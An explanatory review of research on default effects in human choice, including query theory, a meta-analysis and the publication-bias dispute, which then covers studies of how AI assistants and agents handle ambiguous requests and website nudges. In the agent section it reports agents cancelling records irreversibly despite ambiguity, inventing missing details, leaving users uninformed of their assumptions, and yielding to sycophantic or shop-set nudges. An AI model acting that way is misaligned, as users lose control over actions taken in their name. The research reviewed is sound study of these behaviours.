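Dinner and colleagues asked people to imagine that a contractor had just renovated their home and fitted 18 new light bulbs. Some read that the bulbs were incandescent, which cost $9 in total but waste energy. Others read that they were compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost $54 but are efficient. The contractor offered to swap them with no charge for labour. Of the 190 participants whose answers the researchers analysed, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when these were already installed, compared with 20% when the fluorescent ones were. In a second experiment with 126 people, the figures were 47% and 24%.

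One explanation is that the homeowner treats the installed bulbs as a reference point and sees switching as giving up one set of advantages to gain another. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), so they favour what they already have.

Loss aversion describes this pattern without explaining the thinking behind it. Query theory, which Dinner and colleagues set out to test, offers an explanation based on memory. According to this theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why keep these bulbs?" and "Why change them?", and they ask about the default first. Recalling reasons to keep the default makes it harder to recall reasons to change, so people think of more reasons in its favour and prefer it. This is called a constructed preference because people form it while choosing.

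To test this, the researchers had participants list their thoughts and mark which bulb each one supported. They measured the order of the thoughts with the formula

Order = 2 × (*M*(other) − *M*(default)) / *n*

where *n* is the number of thoughts, *M*(default) is the median position in the list of thoughts that favour the default, and *M*(other) is the median position of those that favour the alternative. If someone lists two thoughts for the default and then two against it, the medians are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. As query theory predicts, participants tended to list reasons for the installed bulb earlier, and they also listed more of them.

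The order of people's thoughts was closely related to their choices. In the first experiment, only 9% of those who tended to think of the fluorescent bulbs' advantages first chose incandescent ones, compared with 60% of the others. But someone who already likes fluorescent bulbs will probably think of their advantages first, whatever the default. So in a third experiment, the researchers told 126 participants which reasons to list first. Changing the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people began with reasons for the default. When they began with reasons for the alternative, the shift was only 7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

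This result shows that the order in which people consider reasons can cancel a default effect. It is weaker evidence that defaults normally work by changing that order. Listing arguments for one bulb might push people towards it for reasons unrelated to the default. That push would add to the default effect in one condition and offset it in the other, producing much the same numbers. The case for query theory therefore depends on combining this result with the first two experiments, in which the default changed the order of people's thoughts without any instruction.

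Dinner and colleagues used imaginary choices in their experiments, and they expect reference points to matter most when people know little about the options. Participants who said they did what the contractor seemed to want were no more likely than others to keep the default. If reference points cause the default effect, a designer could weaken a default by asking people to consider the alternative's advantages first.

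### Inattention

A person may also keep a default because leaving it never occurs to them. The other three explanations assume that the person has thought about the choice, at least briefly. Here, the person never compares the options, so they would stay even if the gain from switching were very large. A reminder should help, as should anything else that draws attention to the default, such as an unexpected deduction from a salary.

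Blumenstock and colleagues looked for both effects. Switching rose slightly on the day after the first payday, and the researchers attribute 22 changes among 943 employees to that payday. Later paydays had almost no effect. The researchers then texted a random group of employees their current rate and a number to call to change it. Only 6 of 224 did so. Phone surveys about the account and the employees' finances had even less effect, with 3 changes among 441 people.

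By that time, though, few employees were still inattentive. All of them had attended an hour-long training session, received a personal card showing their rate, and got a text message each payday about where their salary had gone. The trial shows that a large default effect can persist among people who know about the default and how to change it. It is weaker evidence about defaults that no one explains, such as the search engine in a new browser.

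### Four causes of the same apparent cost

All four explanations can fit the rule at the start of this section. Suppose an outside observer calculates that an employee would gain *G* = *u(best)* − *u(d)* by switching, then sees the employee stay. The observer concludes that the opt-out cost is larger than *G*. The table shows what would replace that cost under each explanation if that explanation alone applied.

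| Explanation | What happens | The employee stays if |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Switching takes effort worth *k* | *G* < *k* |
| Implied endorsement | The employee values the default at *e* more than the observer does | *G* < *e* |
| Reference points | Switching means giving up features worth *L*, and the employee counts this loss *λ* times, with *λ* above 1 | *G* < (*λ* − 1) × *L* |
| Inattention | The employee never considers switching | Always, whatever the size of *G* |

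An employee who takes the default as a reference point counts the features given up by switching as a loss, and weighs that loss *λ* times as heavily as a gain of the same size. If the features given up are worth *L* and switching would leave the employee better off by *G*, the new features are worth *G* + *L*. The employee stays if *G* + *L* is less than *λL*. Suppose switching replaces features worth $80 with features worth $180, a net gain of $100. If *λ* is 2.5, the $80 loss counts as $200, which is more than the $180 gained, so the employee stays.

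If four employees each give up $100 for these four reasons, their choices look identical in the employer's records. Only the first would have found switching more than $100 worth of effort. The second may be right to stay, if the employer knows something that the observer doesn't. Researchers therefore can't tell from the records alone whether a different default would make these people better off, which policymakers have to decide when they choose a default. To tell the causes apart, researchers need to change something besides the default, as Blumenstock and colleagues did with the lottery, the reminders and the consultation.

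A default can also have effects that the effort of opting out doesn't explain. After six months, Roshan stopped the matching contributions and asked every employee to choose whether to go on saving. With no default in place, 50% of those who had started at 5% chose to continue, compared with 40% of those who had started at 0%. The 5% group was also more likely to say they could afford to save (71% against 64%). Six months of saving by default had apparently changed how some of them saw their finances, and so how much they valued the account.

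### The combined evidence from 58 datasets

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that combines 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, comparing opt-in with opt-out defaults. It excluded comparisons with active choice, where there is no default, so its average measures the difference between two opposite defaults, not the effect of introducing one.

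The average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine studies that measure different things. The average fell slightly, to 0.63, after adjusting for results that came from the same study or article. In the 38 datasets where people had two options, changing the default shifted choices by an average of 27 percentage points.

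People were more likely to end up with an option when it was the default in 46 datasets and less likely in two, with both effects statistically significant. The other ten datasets showed no significant effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average effect is a poor forecast for any particular default.

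To find out why the effects differed, two trained raters read descriptions of the studies and scored how much each default was likely to work through endorsement, ease or endowment. Endowment means that people see the default as the status quo, which corresponds to a reference point. Ease corresponds roughly to effort, and the researchers did not score inattention. The table shows how each feature was related to the size of the default effect when the researchers analyzed all the features together. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed.

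| Feature of the study | Associated change in *d* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (per point on a scale from 0 to 2) | +0.32 | 0.038 |
| Endowment (present or absent) | +0.31 | 0.044 |
| Ease (per point on a scale from 0 to 2) | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Consumer choice | +0.89 | 0.0003 |
| Environmental choice | −0.60 | 0.028 |

Defaults had larger effects when raters thought endorsement or endowment had probably played a role, but the evidence is fragile. The raters were judging what participants might have thought, and they agreed only moderately on endorsement and ease. The result for endowment was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method. All the recorded features together left most of the variation in effects unexplained.

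Effort may still matter, despite the result for ease. Few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to opt out, and a meta-analysis cannot detect the effect of a difference that the original studies hardly contain. Governments sometimes do vary it. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

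The differences between consumer and environmental choices may reflect how much people care. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that defaults work better when people have weak preferences, as they may between search engines, than when they hold strong and divided views, as many do about the environment. This fits the opt-out rule, because someone with a weak preference has little to gain by switching. Search engines are an awkward example, though, because few Google users moved to Bing when Allcott and colleagues made them choose.

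### The dispute over publication bias

A meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers and journals tend to publish successful studies and leave out the failures. This publication bias is central to a dispute about nudges in general. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich*, defend their meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, which gave an average effect of *d* = 0.43. They acknowledge that they did not correct this figure for publication bias.

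Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging several statistical models and got an estimate of 0.04. They concluded that no evidence remained that nudges are effective at changing behaviour. Szaszi and colleagues used a different correction and got −0.01. But according to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022), Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in every area except finance, so some nudges might work even if the average one does not.

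Critics questioned whether the average was meaningful. The research blog Data Colada objected to combining such different interventions, and Maier and colleagues agreed in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was an important issue. The data include a cafeteria study in which people ate more when they received larger portions, with a reported effect of *d* = 3.08, far above a typical result. That figure covers only how much of the main dish people ate. Everyone who finished the dish had eaten exactly the amount served, which made the standard deviation unusually small. For the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

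That example comes from Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a later reanalysis that challenges the corrections. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if the average is near zero, almost half of the true effects must be negative. Under that assumption, so few negative results appear because researchers left them unpublished. Replication Index argues that the data would look the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones, in which case few failures might be missing.

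Replication Index also uses a method that considers only positive results and does not assume a bell curve. It estimates an average effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, and predicts that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. This is reasonable evidence that many published successes are real. A policymaker cannot use these estimates to predict the effect of a new nudge, because no one knows in advance whether that effect will be positive. They are also too imprecise to rule out substantial publication bias.

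More recently, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) also adjusted for publication bias and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. Their analysis covers more than defaults, but it gives another reason to be cautious about environmental nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues had already found that defaults have weaker effects in this area.

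These averages cover nudges in general, not defaults specifically. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own data on defaults for publication bias, and the results suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Filling in eight supposedly missing results raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. However, they advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much, and they did not apply the kind of correction that reduced the average for nudges to almost zero. The true average for defaults may therefore be lower than 0.68. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since individual trials such as the one in Afghanistan assigned defaults at random, recorded what hundreds of people did with their own money, and found large effects.

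## How do AI assistants settle ambiguous requests?

A default reading can influence users only if assistants act on it instead of asking what the user meant. In most tests assistants do act without asking, although the newest models often hold back when an action cannot be undone and they can see that the request could refer to more than one thing.

### Questions with several answers

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how well language models recognise ambiguous questions with how the models respond to them. They randomly sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. The sample included 575 ambiguous questions, which had an average of 4.3 readings each. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 film versions.

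The researchers tested ten models: six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.5 models and two Qwen2.5 models. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of replies. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant passages from Wikipedia raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and made the models even less likely to ask for clarification.

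Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", which may overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most of the models leaned towards calling questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would identify all 575 ambiguous ones. Without the Wikipedia passages, several wrongly called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. If they had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would often have asked needlessly. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

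The models identified most ambiguous questions but asked about only 5% of them, which is a striking gap. However, the test favoured direct answers because the researchers asked the models to give one. The researchers also sorted replies only into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply counted as an answer whether it named all three actresses or named one and said which film it assumed. The results show that these models rarely asked, but not how often they silently picked one reading. The developers of all ten models have since released several newer generations.

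### Models from 2026

Dutta and colleagues evaluated models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. The models answered questions from AmbigQA, wrote database queries and designed charts, with no hint that the requests were ambiguous. A simulated user with one intended reading corrected any wrong assumption, for up to ten turns.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to answer straight away. On the factual questions, they made an average of 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively. On the charts, they made 1.16 and 1.17. Neither model asked many needless questions. Only about 31% of the conversations on factual questions had no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question.

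The 31% figure sounds worse than it is because of how the researchers built the test. They turned 1,142 ambiguous questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading. A model that knew every answer but always chose the same reading of a question would satisfy the user at once in 1,142 of them, which is also 31%. The test weights rare and common readings equally, whereas real users presumably have the common reading in mind more often. The result is good evidence that models from early 2026 still tended to answer first, but it doesn't show how often they misread real people.

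The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. They also tried more refined instructions, which they developed by using an AI coding tool to look for recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations. The table shows the average number of errors per conversation.

| Task | Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations without errors |
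|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Factual questions | Ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Factual questions | Refined | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Database queries | None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
| Database queries | Ask if ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Database queries | Refined | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
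| Charts | None | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts | Ask if ambiguous | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| Charts | Refined | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

The weighting makes irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation, when the user's meaning is still unclear. Each one adds

1 / *I*^(1 − *r*/*n*)

where *I* is the number of sensible readings, *n* is the number of points the user cares about and *r* is the number already settled. If a request has two readings and one unsettled point, an irrelevant question counts as half an error.

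The simple instruction cut wrong assumptions by more than 60% on factual questions and database queries, but GPT-5.4 then asked many questions that were irrelevant or that the user had already answered. On factual questions, the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The refined instructions prevented fewer wrong assumptions but also led to far fewer needless questions. They may work less well on other tasks, since the 600 conversations came from the same three collections of tasks.

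### When the assistant can act

Many assistants now work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks such as cancelling a booking. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested requests that become ambiguous only when the agent looks something up. In one, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there are two under that name. The user may not know the request is ambiguous.

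The researchers wrote 16 tasks like this, each involving an action the agent could not undo, and varied what the agent's search tool returned. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When only one record matched, the earlier agents acted in 80% of runs and the newest models in 96% or more. The table shows how often they acted when two records matched.

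| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One record and nothing else | 79% | 93% to 100% |

The newest models did much better when the search results showed any sign of a second reservation. When the results gave a count of two, the models always opened the other record and then left both reservations unchanged. More reasoning seems to help. One earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90% at high effort.

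The last row of the table reflects the search tool more than the models. If an agent's lookups return the same information whether there are one or two reservations, it must act equally often in both cases. To avoid cancelling the wrong flight, it would have to ask every time, even when there is just one Sophia Silva. A better tool can solve this problem. In a simulated shop where two customers had the same name and postcode, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations if the search returned the wrong customer first. When the tool also checked the street, agents completed the task about as often as when only one customer had that name and postcode, provided that users knew their street and gave it truthfully.

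Zhao and colleagues also provide some evidence on how often agents state their assumptions. They gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing the action, so an agent could reasonably cancel one reservation and then tell the user about the other. Twelve agents acted in some runs despite a count of two reservations, and eleven of those told the user about the other one in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

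Requests can also lack a detail that the agent needs. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. The models were supposed to complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other, for example because a detail was missing or the requested action was ambiguous. Across eight kinds of problem, the models averaged 81% on the tasks they should complete and 59% on those where they should refuse or ask.

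Some models had more trouble with ambiguous actions than with missing details. Among pairs where it completed the clear task, GPT-5.5 held back in 71% of cases with a missing detail but 37% of cases with an ambiguous action. Claude Opus 4.7 held back in 73% and 58%, respectively. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences mean little.

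An agent that goes ahead without asking for a necessary detail has to fill it in itself. Asked to book a table for Friday evening, it might enter two people because the form requires a number. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents made up missing details instead of asking. Their own scores combine invented details with other ways of going ahead wrongly, so they don't measure how often newer models make details up.

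### Where a default reading comes from

When an assistant answers an ambiguous request without asking for clarification, its reading depends partly on the model's training text. Language models learn by predicting text, so they tend to favour the most common meaning of a phrase. If most emails to landlords about heating ask for repairs, a model will tend to write a repair request. But a meaning that is common in training text may be less common among an assistant's users. For example, people in a long dispute over rent may write about it online more often than people with a broken boiler.

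Models may also fail to recognise some kinds of ambiguity. When the models tested by Su and Cardie correctly called a question ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A model that doesn't detect this kind of ambiguity has no basis for asking about it. The study does not establish whether the pattern comes from the training text or from later training.

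Later in training, developers make a model more likely to give the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Su and Cardie argue that this teaches models to hide their uncertainty. A rater who compares a finished email with a question about its purpose may prefer the email, even if a real tenant would have wanted the question. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would involve training two copies of a model, only one of them on ratings that reward good questions, and comparing how often each asks.

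Companies also steer assistants through system prompts, instructions the assistant receives before the user's first message. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) write in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that these prompts take precedence over what users write and that most providers keep them confidential. A company can edit its prompt at any time, and xAI edited the one for its Grok assistant several times in one week in July 2025.

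When Zhao and colleagues added a single line limiting agents to what the user's words authorised, earlier agents acted on a counted pair of records in 9% of runs, down from 54%. The line also made most of these agents noticeably less willing to act when only one record matched. Two apps built on the same model can therefore differ considerably in how readily they act.

Saved memory also affects how an assistant interprets a request. In OpenAI's example of "the giants", a memory of the user's favourite team gives the assistant good grounds for inferring which team the user means. Other memories are weaker evidence. Suppose an assistant has stored that a tenant once sent a stern complaint to a phone company. It might write to the landlord in the same style, although the tenant must keep living in the landlord's flat. The tenant may also have forgotten that the assistant has a record of the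 complaint.

Finally, developers publish rules on ambiguity and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec favours a stated assumption for some requests and a question for others. Anthropic's constitution is more general. It tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

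Anthropic's wording leaves Claude to judge which ambiguities are genuine. OpenAI's examples include approved replies, which a reader can compare with a specific reply from a model. A model that rarely asks for clarification is not necessarily breaking either company's rules. In the Rochester example, the assistant does what OpenAI wants without asking anything first. To find out how often models comply, researchers would have to count stated assumptions separately from silent ones, which neither Su and Cardie nor Dutta and colleagues did.

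### Passing on someone else's default

An agent can also adopt a default that someone else has set. If a user asks an agent to order milk without naming a brand, and the shop's website preselects one, the agent may keep it. The shop's default then determines which brand the user gets, even though the user never saw the website.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared people with 14 models in a game about choosing a basket of prizes. Players had to spend points to see what was in each basket. People chose the default basket 88% of the time, and chose the same basket 51% of the time when there was no default. GPT-4o, o3 Mini and two other models took the default every time, and GPT-5 Mini took it 99% of the time. Stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people. GPT-5's choices depended on its reasoning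 effort, however. At minimal effort it took the default 99% of the time, and at medium effort it took it less often than people did.

Following the default made sense in this game because the researchers chose it by a simple rule that usually picked a good basket. Nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points with it, compared with 175 for people. The models' responses to random suggestions are more worrying, because a random suggestion is not inherently worth following. When a suggestion came after the first choice, people accepted it 25% of the time, while many models accepted it 42% to 77% of the time. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, suggests that one cause may be sycophancy, in which models learn from human feedback to go along with users, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

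Agents also follow defaults on shopping pages. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, based on six models, to a simulated online supermarket. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. Without a nudge, agents picked the target product about half the time. When the shop preselected it, they bought it 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning. When the shop instead labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction, reasoning raised the share of agents choosing it from 96% to 98%.

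Agents in this experiment were told to select their "preferred product" and were given no information about the user's tastes. When two cartons of milk are similar and the agent has no other information, keeping the preselected one may do no harm. It would be more troubling if agents also kept a preselected product that conflicted with something the user had said, but this experiment did not test that.

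The wording around a default can change its effect. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play two games, one about taking from a shared resource and one about contributing to a common fund. In each game, the model chose a number from 0 to 30. The researchers measured the default effect as

net pull = *P*(*d* | default shown) − *P*(*d* | no default)

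where *P* is the probability that the model chooses the number *d*. A value of 0 means that the default made no difference, and a value of 1 means that it moved the model from never choosing *d* to always choosing it.

In the resource game, the average pull was 0.70 when the prompt described the value as "pre-filled" and said the model could keep it or choose another. It was 0.42 when the prompt said the value was shown by default and told the model to select whatever number it preferred. In the contribution game, the same two wordings gave 0.43 and 0.15. Small changes in wording could have large effects on individual models. When the default in the resource game was 26, which matches none of the game's strategic benchmarks, GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 0.27 under a neutral wording and 0.88 under the "pre-filled" wording.

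Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is used. Their results are stronger evidence that wording matters than that it matters more than the model, because the models also differed greatly. In the contribution game with neutral wording, the pull was 0.96 for Llama 3.3 and only 0.04 for GPT-5.4. A safer conclusion is that a test of one model with one wording is weak evidence about other combinations. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the GPT models, which may have made those models follow defaults more than they would in normal use.

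Website owners could exploit these tendencies. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudging" to mean subtly changing how a choice is presented to influence AI agents without making the choice much worse for humans. A shop could reword the text beside a preselected carton of milk so that agents keep it more often, while human customers notice nothing unusual. A user told only that the milk is on its way would have no reason to suspect that the shop chose the brand.

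## Do users keep an assistant's reading for the same reasons?

The tenant with the cold flat asks for an email about the heating, receives a polite repair request and sends it unchanged. An employee who stays at the default savings rate also goes along with a choice they did not make. Effort, implied endorsement, reference points and inattention could each explain both behaviours. There is much less evidence about AI users, though, and most of it comes from chat logs, which record what people typed after an answer but not what they would have preferred.

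### How often users correct an answer

Explicit corrections seem to be rare in everyday chats. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to do tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only 2.9% of users' messages revised or retried an earlier request, or 3.9% excluding first messages, which have nothing to correct. Most messages (57%) extended the task or built on it.

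Jin and colleagues suggest that users rarely need to rephrase their requests, but their data give some reason to doubt this. Participants privately noted their thoughts as they chatted. One of them, an inexperienced traveller preparing for a conference abroad, found the assistant's checklist generic and thought it didn't account for the conference. The traveller then asked for a structured breakdown without mentioning either complaint. A researcher who couldn't see the notes would probably count that request as building on the task.

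The count also depends on what a researcher calls a correction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. They treated a request for something missing, such as axis labels on a chart, as a sign that the first answer fell short. Jin and colleagues might have classified the same message as an extension. Most of the 109 conversations came from a collection in which earlier researchers had found feedback, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably lower.

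Programmers object much more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. They had all agreed to public logging of their sessions and may be more demanding than most users. Many of their complaints probably concerned bugs, not misread requests. Still, a misreading is easier to notice in code than in an email, because a program that does the wrong thing often fails when someone runs it, while an email that asks for the wrong thing can still read well.

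Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers limited evidence that ordinary users are active too. In 85.7% of 9,830 conversations with Claude from January 2026, users refined the work over several messages instead of accepting the first response. However, Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample leaves out anyone who copied the first email and left. Users can also refine an answer without rejecting its reading of their request, as when a tenant asks the assistant to make a repair email shorter and then warmer.

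None of these rates therefore measures how often users keep a default reading. To calculate that, a researcher would need to know which requests were ambiguous, which reading the assistant chose and whether the user wanted another one. A low correction rate could mean assistants usually guess right.

### Effort

Users can usually correct a reading with one sentence, such as "Make it a formal complaint and ask for money off the rent." But before writing that sentence, the tenant has to read the email, compare it with what they wanted and realise that the assistant could have written something else. If those steps took no effort, default readings should be among the easiest defaults to leave.

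A reading can look harder to change than it is when users don't notice that another reading was possible. The share of dissatisfied users who correct the assistant is the share who notice, multiplied by the share of those who think a correction is worth a message. Suppose that 100 tenants wanted the complaint, 30 notice that they could have had one, and 27 of those ask for it. Making corrections easier could help at most three more tenants, because 90% of those who noticed already made one. An observer who sees only that 73 dissatisfied tenants sent the repair request may wrongly conclude that corrections are too much trouble.

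Some evidence suggests that corrections are still a burden. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates sent or received between December 2022 and January 2024. Students were more likely to stop using ChatGPT if their chats contained revised prompts, frustration and follow-up clarifications, but apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of greater use the following week. Ammari and colleagues argue that students value it when ChatGPT repairs a failed exchange, and give up when they have to manage the exchange themselves.

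The sample is small, and students who revised their prompts a lot may have left because the answers were bad, not because revising was tiring. The study also can't measure the effort of inspecting an answer, which leaves no trace in a log. Ammari and colleagues point out, however, that a student has to notice and name a breakdown before anyone can repair it.

A correction may also fail. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examines whether models fix an answer when a user challenges it in a four-turn conversation, and concludes that users cannot expect the same behaviour from every model. Its tests include questions with no solution, which are harder to correct than the landlord email. A model would probably write a different letter if plainly asked. For that kind of request, the effort of correcting the assistant is probably a minor reason users keep its reading,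 and the effort of checking a larger one, but these studies did not measure the two separately.

### Implied endorsement

A tenant who has never written to a landlord may take the repair request as expert advice on what tenants normally send. The inference has some basis, because a language model's training text contains many letters. But the assistant's reading may come from a habit no one examined, like the Microsoft Word settings in Spool's story.

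Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as authorities on subjective personal questions. In their "ghost-writer" category, which fits the landlord email well, the user asks the model to supply the words for a personal message. A user who brings their own words and wants help with them is treating the model as an editor instead. In 68,000 prompts from 2023 to 2026, oracle use of all types increased. The 52 people who donated their chat histories tended to underestimate how much they used AI in this way, and many were unhappy when they found out.

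Cheng and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 520 people. Participants with warmer and more positive views of AI were more likely to use it as an oracle. Preregistration makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards, but it does not show that these views caused the behavior. People may come to like an assistant because they often hand decisions to it. The researchers also measured how people asked, which is only indirectly related to why they keep an assistant's reading. A tenant may ask for a finished email to save typing, without believing that the assistant knows best.

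Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, came closer to testing endorsement, because they randomly varied what people were led to believe about a model. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models after seeing a page that described the model accurately, oversold it as a stronger model or undersold it as a weaker one. They then worked with it on three tasks, including writing a message to apply for a sales job and making up funny acronyms. The researchers compared each final text with the model's most similar message. They scored similarity based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, with 1 meaning the texts are identical.

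For the acronyms, the average similarity was 0.32 among oversold participants and 0.17 among undersold ones. Implied endorsement predicts a difference in this direction, since people should keep more of a model's wording if they think the model is good. However, the design made it impossible to oversell the best models or undersell the worst, so oversold participants had weaker models on average. Some of the difference may therefore come from the models rather than the descriptions.

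The job application is more like the landlord email, and there the description made little difference. Similarity was close to its maximum in every group because the model's draft already met the requirements. That left little room for endorsement to show, so the result doesn't count against it. The instructions also specified what the message had to contain, whom it should address and how to sign it, so the model made few choices that users could endorse.

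Some experimental evidence involving acronyms suggests that people keep more of an answer when they trust the assistant. A direct test would need an ambiguous request and a user who knows how the assistant chose its reading.

### Reference points

Once the repair request is on the screen, the tenant has a draft to edit and may start by asking "What is wrong with this email?" when the more useful question is "What do I want from my landlord?" If so, the tenant sees the complaint as a change to the draft that would lose its friendly tone but might gain a refund. Query theory similarly predicts that people choosing light bulbs think first of reasons to keep the ones already installed.

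A pattern in Anthropic's data fits this account. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result. But the table shows that they were less likely to examine the basis for the result.

| Behaviour | Share of all conversations | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
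|---|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | 20.3% | −5.2 points |
| Questioning the reasoning | 15.8% | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | 8.7% | −3.7 points |

Anthropic defines the first of these as identifying when the AI "might be missing context", which is roughly what a tenant does by replying that three weeks without heat should change the email. A drop of 5 points from a base of about 20% is fairly large, and it suggests that a finished document may discourage users from revisiting the assumptions behind it, even while they keep polishing the text.

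Another possible explanation is that users who clarify their goal at the start leave less missing context to point out later. Anthropic adds that people may test a program or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat, and that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks. The comparison is between different conversations, not the same request with and without a draft. Dinner and colleagues recorded the order in which people thought of reasons for and against a choice of light bulb, but none of these studies did the same for an assistant's reading. Of the four explanations, reference points have the least direct support from research on AI use.

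### Inattention

A tenant who never thinks of a formal complaint cannot decide against one, and nothing in the repair request brings it to mind.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, describe a "silent mismatch" in which the assistant addresses a goal the user did not have, but plausibly enough that neither side remarks on it. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. According to these classifications, 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Silent mismatches were among the most common types of failure.

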